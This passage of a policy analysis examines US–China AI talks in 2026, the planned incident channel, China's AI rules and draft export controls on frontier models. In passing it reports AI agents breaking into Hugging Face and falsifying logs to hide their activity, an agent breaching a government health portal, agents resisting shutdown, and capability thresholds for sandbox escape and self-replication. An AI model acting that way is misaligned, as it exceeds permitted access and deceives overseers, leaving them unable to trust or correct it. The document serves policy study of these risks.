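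Members could have their own reasons to ask for such a rule. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If WAICO succeeds in spreading Chinese models through Asia, Africa and Latin America, the governments there will depend heavily on whatever testing the developers did before release.

Chinese officials have put more weight on human control when speaking to Americans. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, met two Americans, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, in Xiongan, near Beijing. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he said AI must remain under human control and that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Xi had also raised human control in Washington a month earlier. These few occasions do not establish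 a pattern, but they suggest that Beijing offers access to developing countries and restraint to Washington. If so, an analyst who reads only the speeches made to one audience will misjudge Chinese policy.

### Beijing in May

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
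|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The fact sheet omits AI; Trump and his Treasury Secretary mention guardrails in interviews | The leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | No written account by the next day; the Treasury Secretary describes an agreement on military decisions | More cooperation on AI, and AI systems under human control |

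After the first meeting, only China formally announced anything about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Zhu (2026) gives the same account in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, published in the state newspaper China Daily.

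The Americans confirmed the new AI dialogue only in interviews, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* presents alongside Guo's statement. When Fox News asked about joint guardrails, Trump replied "That could be", but added that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists from getting powerful models.

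That goal is hard to reconcile with the way many Chinese companies release their models, because a criminal group can download an open-weight model as easily as a university can. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld Mythos from the public to keep it away from hackers. A serious agreement on non-state actors would therefore require a bigger change from China than from the United States. Brookings includes open-source models among the issues the two governments must address, along with China's access to American models and the connection between the dialogue and chip controls.

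China's eagerness to announce the dialogue is consistent with both its claim to lead on safety and a wish for calmer relations. According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America led China's side at the 2024 talks in Geneva, and the ministries and regulators that know the technology attended in support. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a "cooperation pillar" in a difficult relationship. The Geneva talks ended without a joint statement or any planned project.

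The agenda could also drift away from severe risks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that the new talks might be broader than those in 2024, and gave youth employment as an example. He thought that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Talks about jobs could well be worthwhile and easier to sustain, but they would not show that either government worries about loss of control.

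### Washington in September

The two accounts of the September meeting match much more closely. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two commitments in almost the same words. The September agreement is the firmest of the three because each government published these commitments, so neither can easily claim later that it promised less. However, neither text explains how the channel would work.

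The main difference was over what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Beijing was more reserved, with a foreign ministry spokesperson saying that China respects the American choice of term (Global Times, *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026), and Xinhua continued to write "AI".

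The Trump administration uses the new name "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems already on sale. The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" may therefore never discuss superintelligence in the usual sense, and its name could mislead anyone looking for evidence that governments fear superintelligence.

Bessent's list of possible topics is better evidence. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The Bletchley signatories had the same kinds of danger in mind. Guo, the Chinese spokesman, welcomed the dialogue but repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. China thus treats talks with Washington as part of a global programme that Washington rejects.

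Trump said the agreement did not mean slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". Vice-Premier Ding had used the same image in Davos to argue the opposite. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi was more cautious than Trump during the visit. But China did not announce any brakes in Washington either.

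### Shenzhen in November

Shortly before the third meeting, Bessent gave the most specific American description of the dialogue so far. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* independently reports the same points and says that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

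This matters because testing before release was central to Biden's policy, and a member of Trump's cabinet was now recommending it to China. But Bessent did not say what he meant by "best practices". Each side might only present slides about tests it already runs. Or technical staff from both countries could agree on a test for, say, help with biological weapons, run it on their own models and compare the results. Only the second would require either government to pay for specialists or reveal something awkward.

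Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted an hour, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its readout, China pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Polish radio station RMF24, in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), adds that the Chinese ministry's statement mentioned keeping AI systems "under human control". The White House had not yet published its own account when the NDTV and RMF24 reports appeared.

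Bessent gave the American account on television on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

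The two accounts may not describe the same thing. Bessent was speaking about the use of force, while the Chinese phrase, as reported, concerns AI systems in general, which could include a chatbot or a runaway research agent. Both accounts mention "human control", so readers might assume more agreement than there was.

The agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House announced it in writing. Bessent's version extends to all major military operations and rests on what one official said in an interview. It also doesn't define which decisions humans must make, so an officer who approves a target in two seconds because the software suggested it would technically be involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two countries agree on such a definition, commanders under pressure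 could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Both governments also had reasons to be friendly that were unrelated to AI safety. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said in the same interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but it also wanted Trump's help. The economist Alicia García Herrero told NDTV that Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. Chinese officials might therefore agree to an AI dialogue mainly to protect their chip supply, whatever they think about the risk of losing control of AI.

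Trump's remarks in Shenzhen give another reason to doubt that the reversal will last. He told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he leaves office in January 2029. An arrangement that depends on two men's friendship is unlikely to survive a change of government unless officials make it routine first.

### "Globalist regulation" and human control

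Trump also spoke to the full APEC summit that day, and early reports disagreed about whether he had rejected "globalist" or "robust" regulation. A longer quotation in the Daily Jagran supports "globalist". He said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Taken literally, the second half of that phrase would rule out an American law as well as a world body. But in the same passage Trump said that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them.

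Trump and Xi were mostly talking about different things, although Xi's call for human control sounds like the opposite of Trump's position. Trump objected to rules made by international bodies, while Xi described what AI policy should achieve and did not say who would check whether anyone achieved it. Trump could accept human control over weapons and still refuse to join WAICO. The global rules that Wang asked for could also be adopted without requiring much of Chinese companies.

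The contrast shows that the disagreement about global governance lasted through 2026, but not that China puts more weight on severe risks. Showing that would require a Chinese proposal that named a duty, such as testing for particular dangers or reporting accidents, which Washington then refused to accept.

An incident channel avoids most of this disagreement because it doesn't require a world body or a shared philosophy of regulation. It may also be near the limit of what is politically possible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the same point about the September results, according to VOA. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes wider cooperation difficult.

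### Did the November round happen?

The US–China texts from September promised a "next exchange" or "next round" of talks on AI without specifying who would take part. The Korea Times thought the White House was probably referring to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the two governments kept their promise, since Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November.

A separate session with officials who understand the technology would be a more meaningful test, but none has been confirmed. Neither AsiaOne's report nor VOA's account of Shenzhen describes one. A private session could still be useful, since officials may speak more openly about accidents there, but outsiders could not count it as evidence until one of the governments confirmed it.

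The status of the incident channel is also unclear. In his speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, and neither account of the meeting mentions anyone using it. Even if the channel is finished, it would be hard to judge from outside, because a year without public reports of its use could mean that there was nothing to report, that officials used it without telling anyone, or that a government hid an incident.

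### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent built by a company in Hangzhou escapes from a test and gets into the network of an American hospital. For a warning to help, the company must notice what has happened and tell the Chinese government. An official must decide the incident is serious enough to pass on and know whom to contact in Washington. The person there has to understand the message and reach the hospital while there is still time to disconnect its machines. If any of these steps fails, American officials will probably learn about the agent from the hospital.

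Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government first needs a system that obliges its main AI companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of. The United States has no such federal requirement for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would create one, which would also help the channel considerably, although its sponsors wrote the bill for other reasons.

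Chinese officials can probably demand information from a company even without a published rule. That might be enough in one urgent case, but only if officials know what to ask. A company that discovers a problem and fears punishment for it has little reason to report it unless required to.

The second requirement is a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

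These thresholds would lead to different results. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved nearly 700 agents, which falsified logs to hide their activity. It would very likely meet Triolo's test, because the agents entered a system without permission, but it might not meet Chan's, because the harm was limited. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's test would not cover that case, because neither country in the dialogue was the victim, although Beijing might have learned something useful from a warning.

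If the threshold is low, officials could receive warnings every week and start to ignore them, since agents may probe outside systems fairly often as companies give them more freedom. A high threshold limits the channel to cases in which the damage has already happened. The governments could reduce the problem by sending routine notices between technical staff and reserving urgent calls for severe incidents. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, similarly told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems, word should reach both leaders quickly.

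Sisson also separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel may be most valuable when the victim cannot tell which has happened. If the Americans found a Chinese AI agent in a power grid, a call from Beijing within the hour could help persuade them that it was an accident and not the start of a war. A government that had launched an attack could make the same call, so the claim would be more credible if it came with technical details that the Americans could check.

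The third requirement is a contact point on each side with people who can judge such details. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work through the existing safety institutions or through new regulators. In Geneva, American technical experts were mismatched with Chinese diplomats. Such a mismatch is a problem because diplomats can pass on a message but may not be able to answer technical questions about it.

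Even a well-designed channel could fail because of secrecy. A useful warning reveals what a company's model can do, how the developer lost control of it, and perhaps which systems it entered easily. Each government has reason to keep those facts from its main rival. Triolo therefore thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high only if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information.

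Most of the experts VOA interviewed expected little from November. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Exchanging information about recent incidents would be a modest step, but it would go further than Geneva did and show whether either side is willing to admit to an accident.

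### What to watch for at summits and in talks

The next chances to learn more are the mid-December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026, and the global AI summit that follows New Delhi's.

These observations would suggest that the reversal is lasting:

- The text of the next global AI summit deals with severe risks and testing. China signs it, and the US refuses because of those passages and not because of its views on the UN or trade.
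- WAICO adopts testing or reporting duties that bind Chinese companies, and Washington still rejects similar duties.
- The US lets the dialogue lapse, under Trump or his successor, and China keeps proposing dates and technical topics for it.

These would suggest that it is unwinding:

- The US proposes wording on loss of control or biological weapons for an international text. If China resists, the two would be returning to something like their 2023 roles. If China accepts, both would be stressing safety.
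- Both governments name contact points, agree on a threshold and confirm that they have tested the channel. This would favour a common turn towards safety.
- One government warns the other about an accident involving its own country's model, before journalists or the victim reveal it. That would be the best single sign of a common turn, since a government that cared only about appearances would have every reason to keep quiet.

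If a Chinese model caused a serious incident abroad and Beijing knew but did not use the channel, that would support the view that only the words changed. If Washington failed to use it in a comparable case, that would show that the American turn towards talks in 2026 was shallow.

Several likely events would not show whether the reversal will last: another declaration that everyone signs because it mentions no particular danger, new members for WAICO, another promise of human control that leaves the term undefined, and a friendly photograph from Miami. The end of the talks would not prove much by itself if the cause was a dispute over chips or Taiwan. A better test could come when the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and technical staff still answered each other's messages about AI incidents, the channel would have survived at least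 one shock.

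## Whether China is making frontier safety binding

The incident channel with Washington would be more useful if Chinese law made companies look for severe risks and report them. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, but as of early December 2026, no published rule required developers to test frontier models for such risks. Officials had promised new legislation, and the commerce ministry had proposed export controls that name some dangerous capabilities.

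### Which Chinese documents are binding

Many Chinese policy documents are not binding, although news reports often call any of them a rule. The table lists the main types, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Type | Who issues it | Force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature or its standing committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, updated in October 2025 |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binding | Regulations on technology imports and exports |
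| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC, the internet regulator | Binding | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standards authorities | Binding | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standards authorities | Voluntary, unless regulators rely on it | Security requirements for generative AI, April 2025 |
| Framework or guideline | Standards committees and agencies | Voluntary | AI Safety Governance Framework |

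Most of what Chinese authorities have published about loss of control belongs in the last row. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the legislature had not yet passed a law specifically to regulate AI, although the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had both indicated that one was coming.

Even a national law may not impose specific duties. The 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but that language doesn't specify which tests a developer must run. A recommended standard can matter more than a law if regulators use it to decide who may launch a product, as they do with chatbots.

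Beijing can also act without a new rule. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, mainly because of data security. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. The episode shows that officials can respond quickly to a misbehaving agent, though keeping a product out of government offices is easier than stopping a private developer from releasing it.

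### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The Interim Measures apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to cover a general chatbot. Before launching such a service, a company must register the model and pass a security assessment. If the company breaks the measures, regulators can issue a warning, order it to correct the problem or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

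Under GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard from April 2025, a company first prepares documents showing that it used permitted training data, followed the rules for labelling that data, and has a plan for monitoring the service. Its model must then pass tests on 31 risks in five groups: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

These tests mostly check a model's responses, not what it could do or help someone do. *Frontier Safety Policies* describes three ways American developers already test a model for dangerous capabilities: asking it questions about dangerous knowledge, giving it long tasks to do as an agent, and comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

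To illustrate the last kind with invented numbers, suppose 100 volunteers try to plan a dangerous experiment using only the internet, and ten produce a workable plan. Another 100 use the internet and the model, and 35 succeed. The model has raised the success rate by 25 percentage points. It might still pass a content test, because each of its answers could look like ordinary laboratory advice. A weak model that repeated a forbidden political claim would fail the content test, even though it would not help an attacker.

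Chinese institutions can already do some of this work. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute with government ties, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model, which is close to what a capability test measures. Developers did not have to pass CAICT's evaluation to launch a model.

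The registration system has other gaps. It covers services for the public, so it would not apply to a model that a company used only internally, like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese standards allow developers to hire third parties for safety assessments but do not require it.

### What Chinese agencies added in 2026

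Several new documents and announcements in 2026 dealt with AI safety. None of them introduced a compulsory test for severe risks.

| Step | Issuer | Force | Loss of control | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on AI agents, May | CAC and other agencies | Guidelines | Listed as "operational loss of control" | None reported |
| Safety benchmark, July | Research centre under the industry ministry | A test still in development | Not one of its six main subjects | None reported |
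| Third edition of the safety framework, September | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | Voluntary | Covered, with recent cases of agents resisting shutdown | None |
| Frontier risk report, September | Authors linked to the CAC | Research and recommendations | Covered, including superintelligent AI | None |
| Legislation and safety standards, 3 November | National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Announcement of plans | Not mentioned directly in reports of the briefing | None announced |

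The May guidelines are the most practical of these documents. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But a duty to "improve" is hard to enforce without a standard for how good the safeguards must be.

The industry ministry's benchmark is closer to the existing chatbot tests. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that in July the research centre was still recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The April 2025 standard has the same number of risks and categories, so the benchmark may just be a better way of testing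 for them. It could still help with severe risks indirectly, because it will include attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and a trick that produces forbidden political content may also produce instructions for a weapon.

The September documents deal with loss of control much more directly, but neither binds developers. The framework has become more detailed since 2024, when it warned that a future AI might copy itself and seek power. The risk report's authors have links to the CAC, so it may indicate what the regulator is considering, but the CAC does not have to follow it.

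Some Chinese scholars describe a pattern of "soft law first", in which voluntary guidance comes before firmer rules. The chatbot requirements followed this pattern, beginning as a technical document in February 2024 and becoming a recommended national standard in April 2025. But an intermediate draft dropped the passage on chemical and biological weapons, so voluntary guidance can lose the provisions most important to frontier safety even as it gains authority.

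The planning agency's briefing on 3 November was the clearest official promise of binding rules. Wang Ruomeng, an official, said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI from development to use. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, reports that the legislation would support data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical guidance. Officials would review the rules regularly and change outdated ones. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes", supervised trials in which they could test products and make mistakes.

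Both Báo Mới and SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, connect the plan to fears of losing control of AI, but this is the journalists' interpretation, and neither quotes Wang making that connection. He spoke about safety risks in general, jobs, and China's continued support for open AI development. A law on all these subjects might contain only one vague sentence on frontier models.

Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Making this a legal duty would provide information needed for the incident channel with Washington. But the reports of his briefing give no deadline for disclosure, no definition of an incident and no penalty for hiding one.

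It is hard to tell how close China's broader AI law is. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into the law, and by November the planning agency was talking about speeding up legislation. A published draft would be much better evidence of progress than this change in wording, because the government has planned an AI law since 2023 and could keep making such statements for years.

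### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that China bans or restricts from export (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Of these, 23 involve AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The Chinese law firm JT&N counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries in its briefing *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Under the proposal, companies would need a licence to export restricted technologies and could not export banned ones.

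These controls would have much more legal force than the safety framework. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, notes that the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's technology trade regulations. Those regulations already allow the authorities to punish companies that export restricted technology without a licence.

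One of the proposed bans covers capabilities that frontier safety researchers worry about. It applies to AI that can generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if the technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville says the benchmarks for the ban include success at escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) and at self-replication. Unlike the framework, the draft sets measurable thresholds for such capabilities. But it would ban only exports, so a Chinese company could still develop the technology and use it at home.

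The other AI bans have less to do with loss of control. They cover models trained on "core data", which is information that could gravely threaten political security, the economy or social order if leaked. They also cover high-performance agents for the military, core government work and critical infrastructure, as well as some very accurate systems for detecting fake content.

### Three ways for a model to need a licence

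Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models. This includes a model's weights, source code and architecture, as well as techniques for training it or running it faster. A model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, or weights.
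- It ranks among the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

The computing threshold matches the main one in Biden's 2023 order, but companies above it would need permission to send technology abroad, whereas Biden's order required them to report test results. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

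The parameter test is more likely to apply to Chinese models. ChinaTalk found four released since mid-2024 that met it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Several other companies had models with about a trillion parameters and could pass two trillion with their next releases. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

A model can have that many parameters and still fall well below the computing threshold because many Chinese laboratories use a design called mixture of experts. Only some of the parameters are active when the model processes each token, which is a word or part of a word. A common estimate of the computing operations needed for training is:

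6 × active parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active at a time, would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens of text, roughly a sixth of the threshold. If all its parameters were active, the same training would take about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. The parameter test would cover the model in either case, but a developer could avoid that test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be just as capable.

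The ranking test would make this kind of avoidance harder, but it is also the vaguest test. According to ChinaTalk, it uses public evaluations from major Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, and the measures could include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. The draft does not name a ranking organisation, and these organisations often disagree. A cheap, popular model could need a licence because many people use it, even if it were much weaker than the best models.

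Early reports sometimes combined separate parts of the draft. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes the two-trillion-parameter test as applying to models trained on "important data". Akin and JT&N treat size and important data as separate grounds for needing a licence, so a model with two trillion parameters could need one whatever its training data. A smaller model trained on important data could also need one, unless it met an exception such as using only important data that is legally public.

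### What is already in force

The bans and licences are still proposals, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on 16 October. It covers exports of every technology on the draft list, including those already under way, and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect.

A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) can add other situations. Companies must judge for themselves whether they need to register. According to MOFCOM, the main information they must give is who is exporting the technology, who will receive it and in which country, what it is for, and how much the deal is worth, and this does not include safety test results.

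ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration system, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. It also connects the clause on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese AI-agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and the companies had to reverse it. Under the new system, officials could object to such a sale without a separate investment review.

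Registration did not immediately stop companies from releasing technology. On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Two quick approvals for leading companies, reported by state media, do not show how the system would treat a smaller company or a more dangerous model.

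The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later JT&N still described the catalogue changes as proposals and warned companies not to rely on the promised exemptions before the final rules appeared. Akin's briefing of 20 November also called the scope of the controls unsettled.

### Open-weight models under the draft

The draft treats a model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users.

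| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer has already made the technology public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes it as a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Customers use it through an app, a website or a connection to their own software | No licence |
| Customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
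| The Chinese company runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Possible automatic licence |
| The Chinese company installs it on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation of the plan to add AI and other technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The ministry said that companies with an automatic licence could export almost as soon as they reported, and that members of WAICO would get extra help with cooperation and technology sharing.

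But Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Such licences usually take ten working days for imported goods. He thinks the ministry mainly wants to monitor open-source releases, since the leadership depends on them to spread Chinese AI abroad. Still, the licences would give officials a way to delay or block a release later. ChinaTalk notes that companies could also hurry to publish large models before the rules become final.

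### Do the controls protect people or technology?

The commerce ministry presented the AI controls mainly as a safety measure. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes its warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such technology to threaten "the shared security of humanity". The ministry also said it wanted to keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious-code technology fits this explanation, as does the biomedicine section's proposed ban on methods of genetically modifying pathogens to give them new abilities. Neither seems intended to protect a profitable export industry.

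The licensing criteria for frontier models make sense for protecting valuable technology but are a poor way of identifying dangerous models. The ministry said it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, but a model that can help someone attack a hospital is still dangerous after a better one appears. A model could also stop meeting the ranking test by falling from tenth place to eleventh, even though its capabilities had not changed. The ranking test also counts high scores for safety, so a company could need a licence because its model was one of the safest in the world.

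The treatment of open releases also suggests that preventing misuse matters less to the ministry than it claims. A company would need an ordinary licence to install its model on one foreign customer's servers, but would get an automatic licence to publish the weights for everyone, including criminals. The ministry may have accepted the risk of misuse because it values open-source AI.

Chinese commentators have openly discussed protecting technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who want to prevent the "outflow of core technologies". HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from Hong Kong, compares the listed technologies to family assets and welcomes the controls as leverage against American restrictions. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant, told Bloomberg that China had chosen industries in which it has a growing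 advantage. Beijing set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to its export-control catalogue after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

Chinese leaders may not see safety and technology protection as separate aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property affects national security. ChinaTalk classifies the rules on frontier models and chips mainly as protection of intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities and sensitive training data mainly as state security. The state security group also includes rules on translation systems for minority languages, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

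The draft is only weak evidence that China is committed to frontier safety, because a government that wanted to protect its best technology would probably have written most of the same rules. The malicious-code ban is the main exception, and it would be stronger evidence of Beijing's concern about severe risks if a similar rule applied inside China.

### A proposal to build safety into emergency planning

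China could also make rules for frontier AI through its system for handling emergencies. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, at a Politburo meeting, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September, the standards committee published guidelines, also voluntary, for emergencies involving generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

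*Frontier Safety Policies* proposes going further. Its main recommendation is to make frontier safety policies part of the prevention and monitoring phases of China's Emergency Response Law, which come before the response and recovery phases. In these policies, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would count as dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches that level.

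Suppose a company's policy says that any model able to copy itself onto outside servers must stay offline until the company strengthens its controls. The company writes this policy before such a model exists (prevention). During training, it tests the model regularly and finds that the model can now copy itself in half of the attempts (monitoring). It disconnects the model and tells the government (response). Afterwards, it investigates why the ability appeared earlier than expected and changes its tests (recovery).

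The proposal would need only two additions to the registration system for chatbots. Developers would have to add a frontier safety policy to the documents they already prepare, and the existing tests on 31 risks would expand to cover catastrophic risks. The government could supply the new tests, perhaps using a set the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. It could set the danger thresholds itself or let companies choose their own, as California does.

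The authorities could make these changes by revising the recommended standard, which would probably be faster than passing a law, though a law would be harder to undo. *Frontier Safety Policies* also gives a recent reason not to rely on voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

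The proposal has weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. Tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and companies that assess themselves have an incentive to report good results. The link to registration would also leave out models that companies use only internally, even though loss of control can begin with those models.

### What a binding testing regime would need

A useful rule must first name the capabilities it covers. For example, "the model must not help an untrained person make a biological weapon" at least identifies the danger, whereas "AI must be safe" leaves a company with no idea what to test. The safety framework and the draft export ban both name relevant capabilities, but the tests for registering a chatbot omit most of them.

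The rule would also need thresholds. The model in the earlier example, which raised volunteers' success rate by 25 percentage points, would pass if the limit were 30 points but not if it were 10. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The government could adopt these or write its own, but it would have to set them before seeing the results, or officials could loosen them for a commercially important model.

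Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests or check them. CAICT has experience with code-writing models, and other state institutes could do similar work if they had enough staff and computing power. Testers would also need access to models before release, including versions without the usual safeguards, because testing only the public chatbot may miss abilities that a criminal could unlock.

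Finally, officials would need the power to stop a release if a model failed. They already have this power over public chatbots, and the export licences could extend it to models that companies want to publish worldwide. Neither power would let them stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

Some Chinese experts and companies already accept much of this in principle. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign universities. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut systems down. The report says it does not represent any country's position. It also treats crime, misinformation and attacks on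 critical systems as more pressing than catastrophic risks, which it considers less well understood.

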